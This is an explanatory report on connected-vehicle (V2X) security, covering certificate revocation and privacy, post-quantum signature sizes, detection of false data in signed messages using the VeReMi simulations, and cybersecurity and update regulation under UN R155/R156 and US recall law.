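Other cars may keep accepting a revoked car's messages until they receive the new revocation list. Before issuing the list, the authorities have to collect enough reports and investigate them. The list then has to reach cars that may have no internet connection. Brecht and colleagues suggest that cars pass it to each other by radio, and cite a simulation of Zurich in which a list from one roadside unit spread across the area within a few hours. It would presumably take longer in the countryside, where cars meet less often.

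Storage is another limit. The design assumes that every car can hold at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes. In a fleet of 300 million, that is enough to list one vehicle in 30,000. If the SCMS revoked 1% of the fleet, the list would grow to three million entries and 120 megabytes. A car with less memory would have to keep only the most relevant entries, such as those for its own region, and would still accept messages from the other revoked vehicles.

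Blocking a car from getting new certificates works without a revocation list, but only after its old ones expire, which can take up to three years. Giving cars only four weeks of certificates at a time would shorten this to four weeks at most. Brecht and colleagues doubted in 2018 that vehicles could connect often enough for this. That objection is weaker now that so many new cars have a mobile connection, although a car left in an underground garage for two months would still come out without valid certificates.

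An intruder in the SCMS could revoke the certificates of large numbers of legitimate cars, each of which would then have to enrol again. The designers concluded that neither such attacks nor false messages with valid certificates would directly endanger lives. Their risk assessment assumed that V2X messages only warn drivers, so it does not apply to an automated vehicle that brakes in response to them.

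### Privacy against traceability

The SCMS has to make cars hard to follow but still allow the authorities to find all the certificates of a car that misbehaves, so that they can be revoked. A simple register of certificates would make every car trackable, so the SCMS requires at least two organisations to work together to learn anything useful. Even during an investigation, a linkage authority can simply answer yes or no when the misbehavior authority asks whether two certificates belong to one car.

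This protection depends on the organisations being separate in practice. The design allows one company to perform several roles if it keeps them apart internally. Boldyreva and colleagues expect that a car maker will typically hire one SCMS provider, with one registration authority and one certificate authority. If a single company runs both authorities, only its internal rules prevent the collusion that would leave a car with no privacy.

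Changing pseudonyms gives limited protection against outsiders. A car at 70 km/h moves about two metres between messages. If it changes its certificate on an empty road, an eavesdropper sees one identity vanish and another appear two metres further on, at the same speed. Brecht and colleagues accept that someone who records all of a car's messages can follow it. They aim to stop an observer with receivers in two distant places from recognising the same car in both. Reusing certificates within a week weakens even this protection, since receivers near a driver's home and workplace will probably pick up some of the same 20 certificates.

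Revocation also ends the car's privacy, because once the seeds are public, anyone can link all the messages it sends afterwards. That may be fair if the car was used for an attack, but most revoked cars might just have a broken sensor. A car that detects its own entry on the revocation list should therefore stop broadcasting until it is repaired.

### The European and Chinese systems

Europe and China have built similar systems. Chen (2026), in *Comparison of Credential Management Systems*, compared their standards and ran all three systems on the same model of in-car unit.

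| | North America | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | ECDSA with curve P-256 | ECDSA with curve Brainpool P-256 | SM2 |
| Hash function | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | SM3 |
| Usual type of certificate | Implicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Who checks the car's enrolment | Registration authority | Enrolment authority | Pseudonymous registration authority |

An explicit certificate contains the car's public key and the issuer's signature. An implicit certificate contains a single value, and the receiver calculates the car's public key from that value and the issuer's key. Implicit certificates are smaller but slower to check, and the North American system took longest to verify messages in Chen's test. The Chinese system took longest to sign them because SM2 needs an extra hash.

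In the European system, which has no registration authority, a car sends its new public key to an authorisation authority, along with a signature made with its enrolment key. The authorisation authority forwards that signature to the enrolment authority, which confirms that the car is genuine. Different authorities therefore handle the pseudonym and check the identity, much as in North America. China follows the North American request process but can use the mobile network's own authentication to set up a secure connection first.

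The three systems are converging. All now use the certificate format from IEEE 1609.2, and Chen and colleagues report that a recent version of the European standard includes butterfly key expansion. But to trust messages from another region, a car also needs software for that region's algorithms and a basis for trusting that region's root authorities.

### What a quantum computer would break

All these signatures depend on the difficulty of recovering *a* from *aG*. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. An attacker with such a computer could work out a car's private key from any certificate the car broadcasts and sign messages as that car. With a root authority's private key, the attacker could issue certificates for any number of cars that don't exist.

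The danger from quantum computers depends on how long a key remains in use. Chen and colleagues assume that a quantum computer would take 177 days to break a P-256 key, a figure taken from an estimate for RSA-2048, another type of key. A pseudonym certificate would expire long before that, but root certificates last up to 70 years and enrolment certificates six. The 177-day figure is a weak basis for planning, because elliptic-curve keys probably take less quantum computing to break than RSA-2048 keys and later machines will be faster. Keys that remain in use longer are still in more danger, so the authorities' keys are the most urgent to replace.

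Old recordings could also become a privacy problem. Someone who records a car's encrypted certificate downloads now could decrypt them later, learn which pseudonyms belong to that car, and use this to trace its old journeys. The broadcasts themselves are not encrypted, and a forged message with last year's date is useless.

NIST's transition plan would disallow ECDSA after 2035, a tight schedule for products that last so long. Abrar and colleagues expect cars sold today to run for nearly 15 years and roadside units for up to 20, so many of them will still be in use then.

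### Post-quantum signatures are too big

NIST has chosen three signature methods that should resist attacks by quantum computers, although the standard for one of them, Falcon, was not yet final in July 2026. Abrar and colleagues calculated how large a basic safety message would be when signed with each. The C-V2X rules they used allow at most 2,481 bytes in one transmission.

| Signature method | Signature | Public key | Message with certificate | Message with digest |
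|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 (today) | 64 | 65 | 301 | 139 |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 897 | 1,735 | 741 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 1,312 | 3,904 | 2,495 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 7,856 | 32 | 8,060 | 7,931 |

Only Falcon-512 fits within the limit. A message signed with ML-DSA-44 exceeds it by 14 bytes even without a certificate. The Falcon figure is probably too low, because it does not seem to include a Falcon signature from the certificate authority. Adding that signature would bring the message to about 2,300 or 2,400 bytes, just within the limit.

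Messages that fit into one transmission may still not arrive. In a simulation of a city junction, ECDSA messages met a target of 90% delivery with up to 30 vehicles per kilometre of road, but Falcon messages met it only with 10. Falcon's larger messages took up too much of the radio channel, and those with certificates often had to be sent in two pieces, both of which had to arrive. Computing time was not the obstacle, since the average delay stayed near 52 milliseconds. Neither method met the target when buildings stood between sender and receiver, which is where a V2X warning would be most useful. The simulation did not resend lost messages, so real delivery might be better.

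The transition would add to the load if cars sent both classical and post-quantum signatures so that older cars could still check the messages. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which channel capacity fell by half once about 30% of vehicles were sending both, even with Falcon-512.

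Their own proposal replaces the large key and signature with a short zero-knowledge proof that the sender has them. It cuts the size of messages by more than 95% and adds only milliseconds of computing with many of the algorithms. However, the proofs use a technique called Bulletproofs, which relies on a problem that Shor's algorithm can solve, so a quantum attacker could forge the proof without breaking the signature behind it. The proposal would need a different proof system to resist quantum attacks, and the systems that do tend to produce much longer proofs.

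### A certificate that is half post-quantum

Chen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the certificate authority signs the pseudonym certificate with Falcon-512, but the car keeps a small ECDSA key and signs its messages as it does today. By their count, a message with a full certificate grows from 212 to 813 bytes, and one with a digest stays at 122. A car would send 1,301 bytes every half second instead of 700. Chen and colleagues assume smaller certificates than Abrar and colleagues do. They also use a stricter limit of 1,400 bytes per message, which rules out a certificate with both a Falcon signature and a Falcon key.

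The authorities and the enrolment certificates would switch to Falcon completely, because the messages between cars and authorities have no such size limit. This would protect the long-lived keys, whose compromise would do the most damage. An attacker could still break a car's ECDSA key, but would have to do so within the week that the certificate is valid. If quantum computers became fast enough for that, the authorities could shorten that period to a day.

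The paper also reports that the Raspberry Pi verified 192 messages a second instead of 104, because Falcon signatures are quick to verify. Most of that gain would disappear in a receiver that caches the certificates it has verified, since the messages themselves are still signed with ECDSA.

A less visible drawback is the loss of butterfly key expansion, which depends on adding points on an elliptic curve. Brecht and colleagues had warned that it would need a new design. In the new scheme, the car generates its own keys and encrypts each public key so that the registration authority can pass it on without reading it. This preserves the division of knowledge, but the car once again has to create and upload a separate key for every certificate. It could do that overnight on a home or mobile connection, so the extra work seems acceptable.

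Falcon's security depends on mathematical structures called lattices, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems faster than experts had thought possible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that Falcon uses lattices of the same class, but that the algorithm has an advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use. NIST (2026) stated on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers still expects the attack to improve and advises designers to make each algorithm easy to replace. For V2X, that means building cars now with enough memory and processing power to run signature algorithms that are not yet standardised.

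## How false data in correctly signed V2X messages is detected

A stronger signature makes a car harder to impersonate, but it does not stop a properly certified car from broadcasting a false position. According to 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), this can happen because someone has stolen the car's cryptographic keys, an attacker has changed its software so that it signs false data, or a sensor has failed, as satellite positioning often does in tunnels. Engineers call all of these misbehaviour, even when nobody intends harm.

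A receiver can check a message against the laws of physics, the sender's earlier messages, reports from other cars and its own sensors. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from simulated traffic.

### Checking a message against physics and earlier messages

Some checks need only one message. If a radio reaches about 500 metres, a message from a car that claims to be three kilometres away is suspicious. So is a message reporting a speed of 600 km/h.

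Other checks compare two messages. A car that reports a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and sends a message every 0.1 seconds should move about 3 metres between messages. If the next message places it 12 metres further on, it would have had to travel at 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120 m/s (432 km/h), so the receiver can safely ignore that position.

Smaller errors are harder to judge. If the satellite position drifts by one metre between two messages sent 0.1 seconds apart, the implied speed changes by 10 m/s. Comparing messages one second apart reduces that error to 1 m/s, but the car can brake in that time. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² reports 14 m/s after one second but has moved 17 metres, which implies a speed of 17 m/s. A check that allows a difference of 2.5 m/s between the reported and implied speeds would flag it. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) found in *VeReMi* that cars sending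 correct data caused this kind of false alarm when they braked for traffic lights. Comparing the implied speed with the average of the two reported speeds, which is also 17 m/s, would avoid it. More advanced checks use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the earlier ones and allows for measurement error.

Lost messages can also make a car that sends correct data appear to be in the wrong place. A car at 20 m/s moves 40 metres in two seconds, so a receiver that gets no messages from it in that time may still place it 40 metres back. *LAST-V2X* (2026), a method for testing V2X safety applications, treats a car as a "ghost" if the receiver still tracks it more than two seconds after the real one has gone, which can happen without an attacker.

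### Comparing neighbours' reports and the car's own sensors

A receiver can check a message against those from other nearby cars. If one car reports a crash in a lane and ten others report driving through the same spot at 80 km/h, the crash report is probably wrong. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2025) reviews many trust models that formalise this idea. Most let the receiver rate a sender by its past messages and by ratings from other vehicles. Some give the task to roadside units, which stay in one place and can collect more reports. However, gathering ratings takes time, and a sender with a good record can still send a false message.

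Counting opinions also fails if one sender can pose as many by using several identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. A car that used all 20 of its current pseudonym certificates could outvote a dozen honest neighbours. According to 5GAA, properties of the radio signal may help detect this, because they are harder to falsify than the data in a message. Signals from 20 cars spread along a road should not all appear to come from the same place.

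The car's own sensors offer a more independent check. If a message reports a stopped car 30 metres ahead and the radar, lidar and cameras all show an empty lane, the message is probably false. But V2X is most useful where the sensors cannot see, such as behind a parked van, and there they cannot confirm or refute a warning.

The receiver also has little time between messages. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, warns that dropping a genuine emergency-braking alert is itself a safety failure. Medam proposes that the car sort each message within 10 milliseconds and pass doubtful ones to a roadside computer, which would compare them with other vehicles' sensor data within another 50 milliseconds. Medam gives no test results for this proposal, which requires a roadside computer nearby.

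An automated car could also slow down moderately when it receives a warning that it cannot check. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 41 to 29 metres, given the one-second reaction time and gentle braking of 3.5 m/s² that *LAST-V2X* assumes. This may prevent a crash if the warning is true, and delays the car by a few seconds if it is false. Braking hard on an unconfirmed message is much riskier, because a car behind may not stop in time.

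### What simple checks caught in the VeReMi simulations

Researchers used to test detectors on their own simulations, often without publishing the data, so nobody could compare the results. Van der Heijden and colleagues created VeReMi as a shared test. It contains message logs from 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each lasting 100 seconds, and labels the false messages. About 10, 20 or 30% of the cars in each simulation send false positions.

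The researchers tested four simple checks. A range check flags positions too far away, a speed check compares distance with reported speed, and a movement check flags cars that hardly move. The fourth flags unknown cars that suddenly appear close by, and it never outperformed the other three.

| False position | Range check | Speed check | Movement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same point in every message | Good | Poor | Good |
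| The true position plus a fixed offset | Weak | Very poor | Very poor |
| A new random point anywhere in the area | Good | Good | Fails |
| A new random point near the car | Weak | Good | Fails |
| Normal at first, then apparently stopped | Weak | Fairly good | Good in dense traffic |

No single check detected every attack, which is a strong reason to combine them. The fixed offset was the hardest to detect because the car reported its movement correctly and only its location was wrong. In dense traffic with 30% attackers, only 30% of the movement check's alarms for this attack were correct, no better than picking messages at random. Comparing messages with the receiver's own sensor data would have a better chance of detecting the offset, but VeReMi has no camera, radar or lidar data to test this.

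Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that the random position anywhere in the area looks more like the output of a broken satellite receiver than an attack. The receiving car should ignore the position in either case, so the cause matters mainly later, when someone has to decide whether to repair the sender or revoke its certificates.

### The two later VeReMi datasets

Two newer versions of VeReMi cover more kinds of false data. *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added realistic sensor errors, and *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation to Ingolstadt, Germany.

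| | VeReMi (2018) | VeReMi Extension (2020) | VeReMi NextGen (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Position | Also speed, delays, replays and false identities | Also heading and acceleration |
| Share of attackers | 10, 20 or 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Model of sensor errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cautious, normal and aggressive drivers | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed training and test sets | No | No | Yes |

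NextGen takes its training and test data from different parts of the city. Otherwise, learned detectors might do well by memorising the roads they were trained on. *Datasets*, VeReMi's overview page, reports that the attacks in NextGen are harder to detect than those in the older Extension, so a high score on the Extension may not carry over to NextGen.

Unlike the original, NextGen does not record signal strength, so researchers cannot use it to test whether signal strength can reveal one sender using many identities. All three datasets are simulated, so their drivers, sensor faults and attackers behave only as the researchers programmed them to. A detector might fail on a real fault that nobody thought to include, such as a badly fitted antenna.

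### A learned detector against decision trees

A learned detector learns its rules from labelled examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, September 2026) tests one that learns from rewards and penalties, with a larger penalty for missing a false message than for raising a false alarm. The detector uses earlier messages and its own earlier decisions. The paper compares it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and gives both the same recent messages.

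The researchers used five kinds of false data from VeReMi Extension and removed some values, because real messages can get lost and sensors can fail. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of false messages caught) and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| False data | Reinforcement learning, complete data | XGBoost, complete data | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, 20% missing |
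|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Constant position offset | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

With complete data, reinforcement learning did better on all five, especially the constant offset, which the simple checks had failed to detect. With 20% of the values missing at random, XGBoost was slightly ahead on constant position and random speed. When the gaps followed a pattern, reinforcement learning usually did better, though XGBoost still led on random speed. These results, from Sedar and Kalalas's own table, do not fully support their conclusion that reinforcement learning also consistently outperforms XGBoost when data are missing.

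The ranking also changed when the simulated attackers tried to avoid detection. In one such test, the reinforcement-learning detector missed most of the attempts and XGBoost missed far fewer. A manufacturer that chose a detector by its score on ordinary false data could therefore choose the one that is worse at catching attackers who try to evade it.

### One false alarm a second

Sedar and Kalalas do not report their detector's false-alarm rate, which must be known before the detector can be used in a car. In dense traffic, with 1,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of accurate messages raises one false alarm every second, or 3,600 an hour. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day in such traffic and reported every alarm, the authorities would receive 3.6 billion false reports a day.

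A detector with an excellent F1 score can still have a higher false-alarm rate than that. Suppose 30% of the messages are false, and the detector's precision and recall are both 0.98. Out of 1,000 messages, it catches 294 of the 300 false ones and wrongly flags 6 of the 700 honest ones. Its false-alarm rate is about 0.9%, which means almost nine false alarms a second on a busy road where every message is honest.

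Test data also contain far more false messages than real roads probably do. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled version of the 2020 dataset with about 3.2 million records, only 59.5% of the records are normal. Suppose a detector catches 95% of false messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If 30% of messages are false, more than 99% of its alarms are right. If only one message in 100,000 is false, a million messages contain 10 false ones. The detector catches nine or ten of them but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms are wrong. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend precision over the false-alarm rate because it reveals such problems, but precision measured with 30% attackers is a poor guide to precision on a road with almost none.

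A receiver can wait for several alarms about the same sender before acting. Suppose it acts only if at least three of a car's ten messages in one second look false. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message would make it act against a given honest car about once in eight million seconds. With 100 honest cars nearby, that is roughly once a day, compared with once a second if it acted on every alarm.

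Real errors are not independent, however. A car that loses its satellite signal under a bridge may send ten wrong positions in a row, and a queue at a red light can trigger the movement check repeatedly. In the VeReMi tests, that check's false alarms were concentrated among a small share of the receiving cars, which suggests that the alarms depend on the surrounding traffic. Waiting for three alarms removes isolated errors but not these repeated ones. It also delays the response, and a warning of emergency braking may leave no time to wait.

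### Whether false messages change how vehicles move

A false message does harm only if a vehicle acts on it. The VeReMi datasets can't be used to study this harm because their simulated cars do not react to the messages they receive. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, November 2026) describes a simulation in which vehicles do react. It covers an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 send false data and another 150 adjust their speed according to the messages they receive. The researchers ran the same hour once without attacks, once with each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine combined.

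False messages changed how vehicles moved. In one case, a stationary car reported travelling at 46 m/s, and the car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later at about 24 km/h. False speed data had the largest effect, with 105 collisions compared with 66 in the run without attacks. In 17 of the 105, at least one car was following a command based on false data.

The effect could also spread from car to car. In another case, a car started moving because of a false message and then broadcast its new speed accurately. A second car received that broadcast and accelerated too. A detector in the second car would not have flagged the message, because it was true.

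Most of the other differences in collisions are too small to interpret. There were ten more collisions with false identities than in the run without attacks, but six fewer with attacks aimed directly at safety applications. False data is unlikely to have made traffic safer, so differences of this size may be chance. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, and repeating the runs with different seeds would show how much the totals vary. Collisions are also an incomplete measure of danger. With all the attacks combined, there were as many collisions as without any, but close encounters rose from 794 to 859.

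The simulation probably exaggerates the danger to a real automated car. The researchers switched off the simulator's safe-distance rule while the 150 vehicles followed commands based on messages, which may help explain the 66 collisions in an hour without any attack. A robotaxi's sensors should detect a stationary car directly ahead, whatever speed that car reports. The results are more relevant to junctions with blocked views, and to any future vehicle whose software gives messages more weight than sensor data. The simulated vehicles also had no misbehaviour detection, so the study cannot show how many of the collisions such detection would have prevented.

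### False data in shared perception

When cars share what their sensors detect, the receiver has much more to check than a position and a speed. The cars may send lists of objects, raw lidar measurements, or intermediate results from a neural network. The receiver combines these with its own data, so false data can make it detect a nonexistent car or miss a real one.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) found in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that false lidar data and false intermediate results achieved the attacker's aim in more than 86% of simulated attempts. They also tested three real cars with lidar and Apollo's driving software at Mcity, and found that the false data could cause hazards such as sudden hard braking. These are among the few results in this field that do not come from simulation alone.

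Their defence has each car share a simple map that marks every area around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver first looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It then combines the maps and compares the result with the objects it has detected. It flags any object in an area that the combined map shows as free, and any moving occupied area in which it has detected no object. The method caught 91.5% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. It can also identify a non-malicious car whose perception has failed.

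The method needs at least one honest car with a view of the area being checked. If only the sender can see behind a van, there is no other map to check its data against. Even the 3% false alarm rate could be too high for driving. If it applied to each lidar scan, at ten scans a second, a car would get a false alarm about every three seconds.

Later work suggests that this defence and others like it are less effective against subtler false data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that existing defences caught fewer than 13% of a new class of attacks. A new detector that focuses on the objects most important for safety caught between 58% and 84%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it still missed at least 16%. A car that uses shared perception should therefore not let it overrule a clear view from its own sensors. The car may have good reason to slow down for an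 object that only another car reports, but it should not speed up just because another car reports that the road is clear.

Researchers have less data for detecting false shared objects than for detecting false data in simple position messages. *Synthetic Collective Perception Message Dataset Derived from BurST-ADMA* (Yüce, 2026) provides a dataset of shared objects for this purpose, but it is also synthetic.

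### From a suspicious message to revocation

If a receiver ignores a false message, it protects only itself. To protect other cars, it has to report the sender. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that broadcasts a position three metres to the left of its true one, so that it appears to be in the oncoming lane. In the North American system, the case would then go through these steps:

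1. Oncoming cars get collision warnings that do not match what happens on the road. They store the suspicious messages.
2. Each car sends an encrypted report to the misbehavior authority. The registration authority mixes reports from many cars on the way, so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a reporter's route.
3. The misbehavior authority looks for reports that might concern the same car and, with help from the other authorities, checks whether they do.
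4. If the authority confirms the misbehaviour, it can have the car's certificates revoked.

*Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications* (Henry, 2019) describes an early format for misbehavior reports. Each report contains the suspect's signed messages, the reporter's messages from the same time, and messages from other cars nearby. The signatures prevent a reporter from inventing a message from an innocent car. The suspect's messages must include the full certificate, but a car sends it with only some of its messages, so a receiver that passes the suspect quickly may not get usable evidence.

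Signed evidence does not rule out false accusations. A dishonest car could use its 20 identities to submit 20 reports that cast doubt on an honest car's position. Henry concludes that the authority must investigate the reporters as well as the suspect. But that reduces the privacy of honest reporters, and some owners may prefer not to report. Henry suggests relying mainly on roadside equipment such as traffic lights, which has only one valid certificate at a time and no private journeys to protect. This seems sensible at busy junctions but would leave most rural roads without a reporter.

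Standards now cover misbehavior reports better than the decisions based on them. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a report format for applications that use its message standards. Its European counterpart, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), notes that Europe's certificate policy still leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future release. Henry found in 2019 that nobody had defined how the misbehavior authority should decide whether a set of reports proves misbehavior. A common format helps the authority compare reports from different makes of car, but does not specify how many reports it needs or how far to trust them.

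The response to a misbehaving car can also differ by region. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) explains that the European system relies on refusing the car new certificates and does not require a revocation list.

Revocation is often the wrong response to an accidental fault. A car with a failing satellite receiver needs a repair, and if it loses its certificates, other cars will ignore its genuine warnings too. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) proposes matching the remedy, such as a software update or control of certificates, to the severity of the misbehaviour. A car that detects its own fault could stop sending positions until the fault clears. If hundreds of cars of the same model report similar errors after an update, the authority should contact the manufacturer before it revokes any certificates, because the most likely cause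 is a fault introduced by the update.

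## How regulators check software, updates and cybersecurity

A manufacturer must monitor its cars after sale to notice that an update has made hundreds of them broadcast false positions. In Europe, the law requires this monitoring, and a government authority must approve each vehicle type before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government usually steps in only when a defect appears. China requires approval before sale and also controls updates to driving functions.

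| System | Evidence | Who examines it | Result | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | Company processes, a risk assessment, a test vehicle | Approval authority or a test organisation | Company certificate and vehicle approval | Risks nobody listed, protections nobody tested |
| UN Regulation 156 (updates) | Update processes, records, a test vehicle | Approval authority or a test organisation | Company certificate and vehicle approval | A harmful update that seems not to affect the approval |
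| United States | The manufacturer's own tests, later complaints and crash reports | The manufacturer, then NHTSA | Self-certification, then a recall if there is a defect | Faults that have not yet caused visible trouble |
| China | Company processes, set tests, details of each update | Government ministries and test organisations | Permission to sell, and approval of some updates | Faults outside the set tests |

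### Auditing the company and approving the vehicle

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments write common vehicle regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers the cybersecurity of cars, lorries, buses and other vehicles with at least one ECU. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

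Approval takes several steps:

1. The manufacturer describes its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding and reducing risks from development until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road. The authority examines the documents, and the British agency also interviews staff. A company that passes gets a certificate for up to three years.
2. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer submits a risk assessment, a description of its protective measures and its test results.
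3. The authority or a test organisation checks these documents and tests some of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.
4. The authority approves the type or refuses it. It must refuse if, for example, the manufacturer ignored a threat on the regulation's list.
5. At least once a year, the manufacturer reports new attacks and confirms that its protections still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate, and the vehicle types may then lose their approval.

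The list of threats includes staff who misuse backend servers, stolen signing keys, blocked updates, false V2X messages and one sender posing as many. It also includes tampering with software before the update process begins, which Uptane's standard does not cover. But the regulation rarely specifies how strong a protection must be. Measures must be "proportionate", and manufacturers must deal with weaknesses "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days.

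Testing only some of the measures also limits what an authority can find. If a vehicle has 200 documented measures, five of them badly implemented, and the authority tests ten at random, it has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. Concentrating on high risks improves the odds of finding the worst faults, but only if the manufacturer rated those risks correctly.

Mutual recognition creates another weakness, because a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority and then sell the vehicle in every country that accepts the approval. Authorities must therefore share their methods and minimum standards at least 14 days before they first grant an approval using them. Other authorities can object, and a UN working group can settle the dispute.

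### The working methods in ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not explain how to do one. Most of the method comes from the international standard ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers list what an attacker could target, such as the braking commands, and the harm that could follow. They trace the possible routes of attack, rate how feasible each one is, and rate the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy. The two ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it with another company or accept it.

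Attack feasibility is the hard part to judge. A team that assumes an attacker needs physical access to a telematics unit will rate an attack on the brakes as much less likely than a team that knows of a weakness in the mobile connection. Both teams can calculate correctly, so an auditor has to question their assumptions as well as check their arithmetic.

ISO 24089 does a similar job for updates. It covers the company's processes, its servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign, which means sending an update to selected vehicles and following up the results. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes it as the standard closest to Regulation 156. Neither standard replaces an approval, but a company that follows them will already have much of the evidence an auditor wants.

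Suppliers cannot obtain approval under Regulation 155, so the manufacturer is responsible for their work. According to the agency, the manufacturer can use contracts to pass security requirements on to suppliers, and ISO/SAE 21434 has a section on dividing the responsibilities. Manufacturers may set different requirements for the same part, which makes extra work for a supplier that sells to all of them.

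### Regulation 156 and the software identification number

The original text of UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021) follows the same structure as Regulation 155, with a company certificate first and then approval of the vehicle type. The manufacturer must be able to identify which vehicles an update is for, check whether it fits their hardware and software, and determine which other systems depend on the part it changes. For every update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the functions affected and confirmation that the software passed its tests.

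If installation fails, the vehicle must also be able to restore its old software or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish it. The owner or fleet operator must be able to learn beforehand what the update will change.

An identifier called the RXSWIN links approvals to software. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. In an example from the consultancy UL Solutions, the identifier for steering software begins with "RX79", because Regulation 79 covers steering, and ends with the manufacturer's own number for that software. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions and hashes that belong to each identifier.

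The RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different software, if they differ only by a small repair that does not affect the approval. To find out exactly what a car is running, an inspector also needs the register. It is still unclear who may see it. The UN's expert group has been asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Without access, an inspector in another country could read the RXSWIN but not check what it stands for.

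Amendments to Regulation 156 became binding on June 4, 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) notification. One interpretation of the new version, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, is that before updating cars already on the road, a manufacturer must assign an RXSWIN for every regulation it assesses, but may leave out systems it does not plan to update.

Responsibility for old cars is less settled. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers are expected to continue security work until no vehicles of a type remain, which may be decades after production stops. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a May 2026 request for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production and on which authority they concern. Losing the right to sell a model would have little effect on a manufacturer that no longer builds it.

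### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers do not need government approval to sell a vehicle. They certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can buy vehicles and test them later. Those standards cover things such as brakes, lamps and crash protection, but have no equivalent of the UN's cybersecurity audit. NHTSA's guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

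The law on defects is much broader. A vehicle can meet every standard and still have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA has applied defect law to software for years. Once a manufacturer decides that such a defect exists, it has five working days to notify NHTSA, and it must repair the vehicles for free. If it refuses to act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. A security weakness can count as a defect before any criminal uses it, as Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall showed.

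States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires companies to have a permit for driverless testing and service, but such a permit is not an engineering approval of each software version.

Federal rules for automated vehicles have developed slowly. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017, but the Senate did not, and Congress had still not passed a general law on automated vehicles by early 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from that time, would require companies to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation announced three rulemakings to adapt standards written for vehicles with human drivers. They cover gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lamps, so they would make it easier to build a car without driver's controls but would not add a check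 on its updates.

### One update under both systems

Suppose a company wants to give its robotaxis a new way to predict what other road users will do, as Waymo did in August 2025. Under type approval, the company would first list the functions that use those predictions, including any rule about making way for buses. It would then assess whether the update changes an approved function or invalidates earlier test results.

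If it does, the company must inform the authority that approved the vehicle. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or require a new test report. When it extends the approval, the RXSWIN also changes, and the company can then install the update and record the result. National law must also permit such changes to cars that are already registered. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise these laws.

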